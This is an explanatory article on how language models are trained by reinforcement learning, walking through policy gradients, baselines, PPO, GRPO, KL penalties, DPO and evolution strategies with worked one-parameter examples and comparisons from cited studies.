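# How human and AI evaluations train an AI: scores, small parameter changes and gradual improvement

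## What are the parts of a training step?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system by trial and feedback. The system acts, an evaluator scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. The evaluator can be a person, another AI model, or a program that checks an answer against a known solution. Researchers first used these methods on games and control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Around 2019 they began to apply them to language models, which now run chatbots and coding assistants. Reinforcement learning is now a normal part of making these models.

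### The model before anyone scores it

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (or often weights), that determine how it responds to any input. Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, explains the idea with a much smaller function, y = a·x + b. Here a and b are blanks, and each way of filling them in gives a different rule for getting from x to y. A language model has billions of blanks or more, and the arithmetic that joins them is far longer.

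The input to a language model is a piece of text, the prompt, which software first cuts into tokens (words or parts of words). The output is a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and carries on until the draw lands on a special token that marks the end. This is sampling. Since every token is a draw, the same prompt can lead to different answers on different occasions. Each possible answer y to a prompt x has a definite probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

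π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for "policy", the usual term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the term to language models, where the policy is a probability distribution over possible answers, determined by the model's parameters. Training therefore changes the parameters so that some answers become more probable and others less.

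The parameters start out as random numbers, so the model at first produces gibberish. Pretraining makes it useful. The model runs over a huge body of existing text, and at each point an algorithm checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss for a single token is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is higher when the probability is lower. The algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Nobody has to judge an answer at this stage, because the text supplies the right next token. As an example of the current scale, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them to process each token, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens.

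The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers usually deal with this by supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token training on example answers of the kind they want. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned V4 this way before any reinforcement learning. This step is not strictly necessary, though. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model for which the company skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

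Pretraining itself is much harder to skip, because an evaluator can only score what the model produces, and a model with random parameters would almost never produce an answer that deserves a good score. In a simple game, by contrast, even random moves sometimes succeed. Lambert therefore treats a strong starting model as necessary for the method to work.

### One step, in order

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop in which the model generates answers, something evaluates them, and the model is then updated. R1-Zero is a good worked example because DeepSeek-AI published its settings.

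A training step begins when a program draws prompts from a set the developers collected beforehand. For R1-Zero, the prompts were mathematics, programming and logic questions with checkable answers, and each step used 32 of them.

The model then samples answers to each question. In R1-Zero's training, it sampled 16 per question, or 512 per step. Each answer, including its reasoning, could be up to 32,768 tokens long for most of the training and up to 65,536 near the end. This stage, called the rollout, tends to be the slow part. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which it took from 70% to over 90% of a step's time. Their own figures are lower, at 49% on ordinary workloads and 58% on ones with long reasoning.

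Next the evaluator scores each answer. R1-Zero's evaluator was a set of programs that checked the format and either compared the final answer with the known one or ran the submitted code against test cases. The reward is the number, calculated from the scores, that goes into the formula for the update. With language models, the reward usually covers the whole answer, so if a ten-page solution has one bad line, the reward doesn't identify which line it is.

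An algorithm then uses the policy-gradient formula to compute a small change to every parameter from the sampled answers and their rewards. Applying the change completes the training step, and the updated model answers the next batch of prompts. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million sampled answers.

Gholipour and colleagues note that in practice developers may split, reorder or overlap the stages, mostly to keep expensive hardware from sitting idle. Similarly, in R1-Zero's training, the model produced 8,192 answers in one go, and the algorithm then made sixteen updates from them, using 512 answers for each. By the sixteenth update, the answers came from parameters that were fifteen updates out of date. The updated model might no longer give those answers with the same probabilities, so the usual formulas include a correction for the difference.

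### Who does what

The evaluator never edits the parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank answers that models had produced. A contractor could rank a rude answer low, but could not directly make the model less rude. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. In the reinforcement learning stage, the prompts carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm used those scores to change the parameters.

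In the standard set-up, the model is not shown its score either. A forum essay, *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, illustrates this by describing the training loop as the model would experience it if it were conscious. The model would wake without memories, do a task, lose consciousness, and wake again without memories but with slightly different tendencies. It would never receive a reward. The score is not in the text the model processes, and it affects the model only through the change in the parameters. A comment under the essay adds that developers could give the model the reward as input, but usually don't.

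A model that uses tools may run a test partway through a coding task, and the result then becomes part of the text it processes. This result is not the score, but it may contain much the same information as the score if the evaluator later runs similar tests.

### Which way to move, and how far

To choose a change for each of a trillion parameters, nearly all large-scale training uses the gradient, though an algorithm could also try random changes. For each parameter, Cotra asks how much performance would change if you raised it a little and held all the others fixed. The gradient is the list of answers, with one number for each parameter.

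If a model has three parameters and the gradient of its average reward is (2, −0.5, 0), raising the first parameter slightly would increase the reward. Raising the second would reduce the reward at a quarter of that rate, so the second parameter should go down. Changing the third slightly would make no difference at present. The sign of each number gives the direction in which to change the parameter, and its size gives the strength of the change. Software can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the model's arithmetic, without testing each parameter separately.

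The gradient leaves open how far to move. A number that the developers choose, the learning rate, settles this. In Lambert's notation the update is

θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, J(θ) is the average reward to expect from a model with those parameters, ∇J(θ) is its gradient, and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.01, the three parameters above would change by 0.02, −0.005 and 0.

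Actual learning rates are even smaller. Lambert reports a peak of 0.0003 in pretraining for OLMo 2, an openly documented model, and 0.00001 in its supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-AI used 0.000003 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. These figures are only roughly comparable, because working systems pass the gradient through an optimiser, a routine that rescales and smooths it before the parameters change.

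### A model with one parameter

The same machinery fits into an example small enough to work through with a pocket calculator. There is one prompt, and there are two possible answers, A and B. The model has a single parameter, z, and the probability that it gives answer A is

p(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The formula for p(A) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. B has the remaining probability, 1 − p(A). A has a probability of about 0.73 at z = 1 and about 0.27 at z = −1. Training starts at z = 0, where each answer has probability 0.5. The evaluator gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and these scores serve directly as rewards.

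The average reward is then p(A) × 1 + p(B) × 0 = p(A), which starts at 0.5. Raising z from 0 to 0.1 increases the average reward to about 0.525. The slope is therefore 0.025 / 0.1 = 0.25, and because there is only one parameter, this slope is the whole gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update moves z from 0 to 0.025, which raises the probability of A from 0.5 to roughly 0.506.

The step is small, even though A is plainly the better answer, because the slope of 0.25 holds only close to z = 0. Using that slope all the way to z = 4 would predict an average reward of 1.5, which is impossible when the best score is 1. The true average there is 0.98. In this toy case a long step does no damage, since a larger z is always better. But in a large model the effect of one parameter depends on the values of the others, so a long step can lower the average reward.

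Pretraining lowers a loss and reinforcement learning raises a reward, but these are the same operation with the sign changed. If the loss is defined as minus the average reward, its slope at z = 0 in the example is −0.25. Gradient descent moves against the slope of the loss, so z changes by −0.1 × (−0.25) = +0.025. Gradient ascent moves with the slope of the reward, so z also changes by 0.1 × 0.25 = +0.025. Training software is generally written to minimise a loss, so developers put a minus sign in front of the quantity they want to increase, as Lambert's code samples do.

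In the example, the slope came from a known formula and the scores of both answers, but a real algorithm has only the answers that the model happened to produce. How does it get a gradient from a few scored samples? What happens to the model if the evaluator was wrong to prefer A? And if the evaluator could never have come up with A unaided, can repeating the step still make the model better than its evaluator?

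## How does a score change the model's parameters?

In pretraining, a formula links the model's parameters to the loss, so software can calculate the gradient. But if a contractor reads an answer and gives it 7 out of 10, the score depends on the contractor's judgment. No formula links the parameters to that score, so software can't differentiate it. Automatic tests have a similar problem, because a tiny change to one parameter usually leaves the submitted code, and therefore the test result, unchanged.

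The solution is to differentiate the probability of an answer instead of its score. The score of a particular answer is a fixed number, but the probability that the model gives that answer depends on the parameters through a known formula. Williams (1992) set out the general method in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and named it REINFORCE. The methods that developers now use on language models are mostly variants of it.

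### Deriving the policy gradient

Take a single prompt x, and let r(y) be the reward that answer y would receive. The average reward is a sum over every possible answer, with each reward weighted by the probability of the answer:

J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(y)

Changing the parameters changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y | x)

This is correct, but nobody could calculate it, because the sum covers every text the model could possibly write. A rule from calculus helps here. The gradient of log π is ∇π divided by π, which means that ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this gives

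∇J(θ) = Σ π(y | x) r(y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

where E stands for the expected value, or long-run average. Each term now has the weight π(y | x), which is also how often sampling produces y. So an algorithm can estimate the sum by sampling some answers, multiplying each reward by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, and averaging the results. An estimate from one answer may be far off, but the average over many answers approaches the true gradient.

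The factor ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make answer y more probable. Pretraining software already computes this kind of gradient, because the pretraining loss is minus the log-probability of a text. REINFORCE is therefore next-token training on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its score. The score contributes only one number to the update, and the billions of numbers in the direction are calculated from the model and the text it has just produced.

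Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, but this does not guarantee that training ends at the best possible model. He reported that the algorithm tended to get stuck at local optima, where every small change makes things worse but a better solution exists further away, and that it was generally slow even when it worked.

### Baselines and advantages

The one-parameter model from the previous section starts at z = 0, where answers A and B each have probability 0.5. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, and the true gradient is 0.25. For this model, the slope of log p(A) is 1 − p(A), which is 0.5 at the start, and the slope of log p(B) is −p(A), or −0.5. An algorithm that sees one sampled answer gets these estimates:

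| Sampled answer | Reward | Slope of its log-probability | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 × (−0.5) = 0 | (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 |

A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before using it, and the difference is called the advantage. Without a baseline, sampling A gives a gradient estimate twice the true value, and sampling B gives no update. The two estimates average to the true gradient of 0.25, as derived. With a baseline of 0.5, which is the average reward here, both samples give the true gradient. At a learning rate of 0.4, either one moves z from 0 to 0.1 and raises the probability of A to about 0.525. Sampling B, the bad answer, now helps too, because its advantage is negative and the update makes it less probable.

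Subtracting a baseline from the rewards doesn't change the average parameter change, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which answer the model sampled. Probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one answer's probability lowers the others by the same total amount. In the example, the average slope of the log-probability is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0, so subtracting the same number from both rewards has no effect on average.

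The baseline matters more when all the scores are positive. Suppose the evaluator gives A 11 points and B 10. The gap and the true gradient are the same as before, but the estimates without a baseline are now 5.5 for A and −5 for B. At a learning rate of 0.4, a single sample of A would raise the probability of A to 0.90, and a single sample of B would cut it to 0.12. In the second case, the model would then mostly sample B, and each sample would earn 10 points and make B still more probable. Williams described this as a biased random walk that can end at the inferior answer. With any baseline between the two scores, every step in this example raises the probability of A.

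The perfect agreement in the table depends on starting at 0.5. At z = 1, the average reward is 0.73 and the true gradient is about 0.20, but with the average as baseline, sampling A gives an estimate of 0.07 and sampling B gives 0.53. The average reward is a convenient baseline and usually a good one, but it doesn't minimise the variance, meaning the spread of the estimates around the true gradient. Williams noted this and cited simulations by Dayan in which the variance-minimising baseline sped up learning only slightly. Averaging over more answers also reduces the variance, but halving the typical error takes four times as many answers.

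### One score for thousands of tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per token. If the whole answer has a single advantage, that advantage multiplies every term. Suppose a model works through a problem in 5,000 tokens, including a 1,000-token detour that it later abandons. If the final answer is right, the update makes the detour more probable along with the useful steps. If a slip in the last line makes the answer wrong, the update also makes the good reasoning before it less probable.

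This is the credit assignment problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces it to the reward being zero at every token except the last. Williams had seen the same problem in small networks that received one score at the end of each episode. They learned especially slowly, which didn't surprise him, since the method spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before the score.

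Training on a single score for a whole answer works because the errors in crediting individual tokens tend to cancel. If a filler phrase has no effect on whether the answer is right, it appears in good and bad answers alike, and the changes that make it more or less likely average to zero. A step that helps appears more often in good answers, so it becomes more likely overall. This averaging takes many samples, and longer answers have more irrelevant tokens to average out. Developers can reduce the problem by scoring each reasoning step separately, but then a person or an automated system has to judge the steps.

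### Answers the model never gives

The estimate uses only the answers the model sampled. If the one-parameter model started at z = −10, the probability of A would be about 0.000045, and it would take about 22,000 samples on average to get A once. Until then, every reward would be 0, so the samples would provide no evidence that A was better than B, and z would not change.

*Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) compared two rewards on a task of assigning words to categories. The first gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Exact matches were so rare that the average reward stayed near zero for 100,000 episodes. The second gave partial credit for answers close in meaning, and the average reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two rewards measure different things, so their levels aren't comparable, but only the second produced steady learning.

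Training can make an answer more probable even if the model never sampled it. Making bad answers less probable raises the total probability of all the others, and reinforcing a good answer also changes parameters that affect similar answers. But these effects are indirect, and the score doesn't indicate which unsampled answers should become more probable.

### PPO and GRPO

Plain REINFORCE uses each batch of answers once. When developers make several updates from the same batch, as DeepSeek-AI did with R1-Zero, the later updates rely on answers from an out-of-date model. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this through the ratio

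ρ = (probability of the answer under the current model) / (probability under the model that sampled it)

The algorithm multiplies the advantage A by this ratio, which corrects for the change in probabilities, and it limits how much the ratio can contribute. For each answer it maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" forces ρ to stay between the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2. Once a good answer has become 20% more probable than when the model sampled it, the formula gives no further gain for raising it, and that answer stops influencing the update. The same happens to a bad answer once its probability has fallen by 20%. If a bad answer has instead become more probable, the minimum selects the unclipped value, so the update can still correct it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes the cost of clipping, which is that it makes repeated updates more stable but introduces some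 bias into the gradient.

PPO also needs a baseline, which normally comes from a second model called the critic or value model. The critic learns to predict the reward from the prompt and the text so far. It can give different advantages to different tokens, which helps with credit assignment if its predictions are good. It also takes a lot of memory and computation. According to *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), the critic is usually about as large as the model being trained.

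Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use a critic. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the group's average reward is the baseline. If it gives four answers and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The correct answer is then 0.75 above the baseline, and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.433, which gives advantages of about 1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the baseline adjusts for difficulty because all four answers respond to the same prompt. A correct answer therefore earns a larger advantage on a hard question than on an easy one.

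The group average includes the answer's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled answer. A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each answer only with the others. With the same four answers, its advantages are 1 for the correct one and −0.33 for each wrong one. These are the differences of 0.75 and −0.25 multiplied by 4/3, so breaking the rule changes only the size of the step, not its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation has more effect, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or right. Some developers leave this division out. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), for example, omits it when training a model for advanced science and mathematics problems.

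If every answer in a group has the same score, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that this holds however many of the answers were wrong. With R1-Zero's groups of 16, if the model gets a question right 1% of the time, all 16 answers would be wrong about 85% of the time, and the group would add nothing to the gradient. Larger groups help, but in *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), going from 5 to 10 answers per prompt increased training time by 70% as well as raising rewards. For the final training run, the developers removed the questions that the model always or never answered correctly.

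### The penalty for drifting

Clipping limits how far the model moves on each batch, but thousands of small moves can still take it a long way from where it started. Many developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

J(θ) = E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers from the current model. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. Developers choose β, which sets the strength of the penalty.

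In the one-parameter example, training without a penalty would raise z forever, and B's probability would gradually shrink toward zero. With the penalty, the best value of z is 1/β, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the average reward. If β is 0.5, the best value is 2, which gives A a probability of 0.88 and B a probability of 0.12.

The penalty is meant to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that with β = 0 the objective makes no reference to the starting model, so the model could lose other abilities. The penalty also limits the damage when the score measures quality imperfectly.

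Results differ on how much the penalty matters. In *NebulaExp-8B*, removing it slightly slowed training and had a negligible effect on final performance. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing a KL penalty made GRPO collapse, with errors rising during training. But those models were learning from scratch, and the penalty tied them to the recent version that had produced the samples, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of tying a model to its pretrained version. *Aryabhata 2* dropped the penalty because the frozen copy did not fit into the memory of the two processors used.

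### DPO: learning from preferences without a reward step

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the same penalised objective but skips the reward step. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each marked with the answer the evaluator preferred.

The best policy under the KL penalty has a simple property. For any two answers, the difference in their rewards equals the difference in β log(π/π_ref). In the example, the reward gap of 1 equals βz, which is 0.5 × 2. This relation also works in reverse, so that any policy implies a set of rewards, namely those for which it would be the best policy. DPO treats β log(π/π_ref) as the reward of an answer and adjusts the parameters until these implied rewards fit the evaluators' preferences. The loss for one pair is

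−log σ( β log[π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] )

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function. The formula contains only probabilities of texts that are already in the data. The evaluator's verdict decides which text is y₁, and ordinary gradient descent does the rest.

With β = 0.5 and one recorded preference for A over B, the slope of this loss at z = 0 is −0.25, so a learning rate of 0.4 moves z to 0.1, as in the policy-gradient example. Under the logistic function, a reward gap of 1 means that evaluators choose A about 73% of the time. If they do, DPO on many such choices settles at z = 2, the same endpoint as in the policy-gradient example. If they chose A every time, z would keep rising.

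DPO takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything during training. The preferred answer can also come from a person or a stronger model, so DPO can raise the probability of an answer that the model would hardly ever sample. Its weakness, as Pan and colleagues note, is that the pairs are fixed. As the model changes, it starts to make mistakes that the pairs don't cover. Researchers disagree on whether DPO is reinforcement learning. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) lists it as an alternative to reinforcement learning, but *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counts it among seven widely used reinforcement learning algorithms.

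All of these methods remain in use, though policy-gradient methods are the most common in the reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for V4 with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then combined them into a single model. Developers often change the details of a method. For example, *Aryabhata 2* uses GRPO with different clipping limits for increases and decreases, and it ignores answers that hit the length limit.

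### How much information is in a score?

If the only possible scores are right and wrong, one score carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and it carries that much only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, a score carries about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is so predictable.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares the information a model gets from a score with what it gets from pretraining, where each token provides up to 16 bits at the start and perhaps 3 later on. For a reasoning problem that takes more than 10,000 tokens, a right-or-wrong score provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, and for a task with a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. The article notes that partial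 credit would raise them and that some bits are far more useful than others.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same count to whole training runs. R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. The company also tested whether storing so little information requires many parameters. It froze a model with 8 billion parameters, added about 3 million adjustable numbers, and trained only those on mathematics problems with a policy-gradient method. The model performed as well as when all 8 billion parameters were trained.

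*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, argues that so few bits can improve a model so much because every bit of a score concerns success at the task, while most of the information in pretraining text concerns something else. It cites strong gains after as few as ten training steps. Ten steps of the size used for R1-Zero would involve 5,120 answers, and so at most 5,120 bits.

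The essay also points out that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides a signal at every token. This is weaker support than it seems, because with freshly sampled answers and rewards of 1 and 0, such fine-tuning makes the same update as REINFORCE without a baseline. It may therefore do worse because it doesn't train against failed answers, not because its signal is less relevant.

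The more secure part of the argument is that training on scores depends on what the model can already do. A few thousand bits cannot teach a model a language, but they can be enough to make it choose one of its existing approaches more often. Developers therefore prepare a model for hard tasks with extra next-token training on similar material, often called mid-training, so that it succeeds often enough for the scores to be informative.

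## Can random changes to the parameters do the same job?

A policy-gradient algorithm tries out different answers and then calculates how to change the parameters. Evolution strategies, an older family of methods, try out different parameters instead. A program makes many copies of the model, each with different random noise in its parameters, and an evaluator scores them. The algorithm then moves the model's parameters towards the noise that came with better scores, without computing a gradient.

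### The algorithm

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models with a simple version of the method. Each step has five parts:

1. Draw N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, with one number for every parameter. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Multiply each list by a small noise scale σ and add it to the current parameters θ. This gives N variants of the model.
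3. Have every variant answer the same prompts. Call the average reward of variant i Rᵢ.
4. Subtract the mean of the N rewards from each Rᵢ and divide by their standard deviation. Call the result Zᵢ.
5. Update the parameters:

θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

If a variant did better than average, its Z is positive and the update adds a little of its noise; if it did worse, the update subtracts a little. The program then discards the variants and starts again from the new θ. GRPO normalises rewards in the same way, but it compares several answers from one model instead of several models.

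In the one-parameter example, we can start at z = 0 and try z = +0.1 and z = −0.1. The probability of A, and so the expected score, is about 0.525 at z = +0.1 and 0.475 at z = −0.1. We can then estimate the slope without the formula for p(A), as (0.525 − 0.475) / 0.2 = 0.25, which is the same value the gradient method gave.

Those expected scores are averages over many answers. If each variant gives only one answer, its score is 0 or 1, and the slope estimate is 5, 0 or −5. The estimates still average 0.25, but a single one is nearly useless. Using z = +1 and z = −1 gives estimates of 0.5, 0 or −0.5, which are ten times less noisy. Their average is 0.23, slightly off the true slope because the logistic curve bends. Larger perturbations reduce the noise but make the estimate of the local slope less accurate.

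### Noise in the parameters instead of the outputs

Evolution strategies need much less memory, because the software only has to run the model forwards. It doesn't have to store the noise, since it can regenerate each list of random numbers from the generator's seed. *ESSAM* (Sun, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model with 8 billion parameters by PPO took 314 GiB of memory. The paper's variant of evolution strategies, which uses as much memory as the plain method, needed on average an eighteenth as much memory as PPO and a tenth as much as GRPO.

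The source of randomness differs too. In policy-gradient training, the randomness comes from sampling tokens. Qiu and colleagues had each variant always choose its most probable token, so one draw of parameter noise determined all of its answers. The algorithm then has to work out which parameters deserve the credit instead of which tokens, and there are far more parameters than tokens.

Because the score is given to a whole model, it can depend on a combination of separate outputs. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used such a score to train models to report whether they knew something. Each variant answered a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, said whether it knew the answer. A "yes" scored 2 points if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, while a "no" scored 1 either way. The researchers measured how well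 the reports separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance. Training raised this measure from 0.29 to 1.02 for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

Park and colleagues chose evolution strategies because backpropagation cannot compute gradients across separate conversations. But a policy-gradient algorithm wouldn't need those gradients. It could add the log-probability gradients of the two answers and multiply the sum by the joint score. The main advantage of evolution strategies here is that they need no such special arrangement.

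### Why billions of parameters seemed too many

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction, including the gradient. With d parameters, typically about 1/√d of a random step's length lies along the gradient, or about 1/84,000 for a model with 7 billion parameters. Averaging over N variants increases this fraction only by a factor of √N.

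Earlier work seemed to confirm the problem. Qiu and colleagues note that previous projects used 10,000 or more variants per step on models with at most a few million parameters. They also cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and colleagues, in which the work needed to explore parameters grows with the square of their number.

Qiu and colleagues nevertheless used only 30 variants per step. They trained seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. With the same number of scored samples for each method, their method raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings and 17.9 for PPO. It raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither PPO nor GRPO got it above 0.5%.

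Later comparisons are less favourable. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different one of GRPO. Two of their models also appear in the earlier tests, so the Countdown accuracies can be set side by side:

| Model | Source | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
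| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, the two results for evolution strategies nearly agree, but the GRPO results differ by 23 points. The evaluations may have differed in other ways, but much of evolution strategies' original advantage seems to have come from weak GRPO runs. Across four tasks and two models, Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight cases, usually by less than five points.

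The methods also scored close together in other tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Sun and colleagues report averages of 76.0% for plain evolution strategies, 77.7% for PPO and 78.3% for GRPO. But in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found that evolution strategies led GRPO by 1.5 to 5.2 points on all four tasks after 300 steps, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The two approaches are therefore about equally good on small models and narrow tasks, but these results don't show how they would compare on the largest models.

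### Why thirty variants are enough

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that the model kept improving even though, for much of a training run, all 30 variants scored worse than the model they came from.

Suppose the current model scores 0.80 and two variants with opposite noise score 0.70 and 0.74. Both variants are worse than the current model, but comparing them shows which direction is better. If the score follows a parabola along this line, a step one-eighth as long in the better direction would raise the score to about 0.801.

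Having many parameters helps with this, because random changes to billions of them all have almost exactly the same overall size. Every variant therefore loses about the same amount from going too far. Subtracting the average reward removes most of that shared loss and leaves the differences between directions. Dailey and colleagues also tried noise four to ten times smaller. More of the variants beat the current model, but training made less progress because small irregularities in the score hid the differences between directions. This is the same trade-off as in the one-parameter example.

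The 30 variants still give a very poor estimate of the gradient. Dailey and colleagues calculate that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, each step moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the improving direction. Training works because movement in most of those irrelevant directions hardly changes how the pretrained model behaves. Averaging over more variants reduces the irrelevant movement, but in a test on small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per step levelled off at around 30 variants.

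Random changes may work less well when a model starts from random parameters. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes pretraining a language model with evolution strategies, which was feasible only with very large populations.

### Drift and forgetting

Irrelevant movement adds up over a training run. Hoy and colleagues treat it as a random walk, in which the expected squared distance from the starting parameters after T steps is

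α² T d / N

The runs used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with about 4 billion parameters. After 100 steps, the formula predicts a distance of about 87. The measured distance after training on Countdown was 87.3, so nearly all of the movement was drift. GRPO moved the same model by only 1.0 and reached almost the same accuracy, 74.5% against 75.1%.

Drift can damage abilities that the training never tested. Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn and then checked it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues trained only on Countdown and tracked accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. With evolution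 strategies, it kept falling even after progress on Countdown had nearly stopped at about 200 steps, and it eventually reached about 10% below its best value.

Qiu and colleagues had found more encouraging results when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers. One setting of evolution strategies earned an average reward of 0.89 with a KL divergence of 0.27 from the original model. A GRPO setting with a similar reward of 0.91 had a divergence of 1.59. With little or no KL penalty, GRPO also sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which evolution strategies never did. But these results come from a single task, and low divergence on the prompts used to measure it doesn't rule out damage elsewhere. The drift formula is a reason to stop early, and in Hoy and colleagues' tests, training for 100 steps per task did much less harm to earlier tasks than training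 for 300.

### Are good models common near a pretrained one?

If a pretrained model tolerates most random changes, some of them might improve it by luck. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often this happens. They define solution density as the probability that a random change raises a model's score on a task by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here s is the score, and each number in ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0. The standard deviation was 0.005 in these experiments. For several values of m, the density rose steadily with model size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Gan and Isola call the region around a large model a thicket because improved models are so common there.

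The improvements were usually specific to a task. Gan and Isola tested 500 random variants on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. A variant that ranked high on one task often ranked low on another, and the rankings agreed less in larger models. In a separate experiment, they trained a tiny network to continue curves such as sine waves and straight lines. Random changes produced usefully different predictions only if the network had first been trained on several kinds of curve. This suggests that the effect comes from varied pretraining and not just from size.

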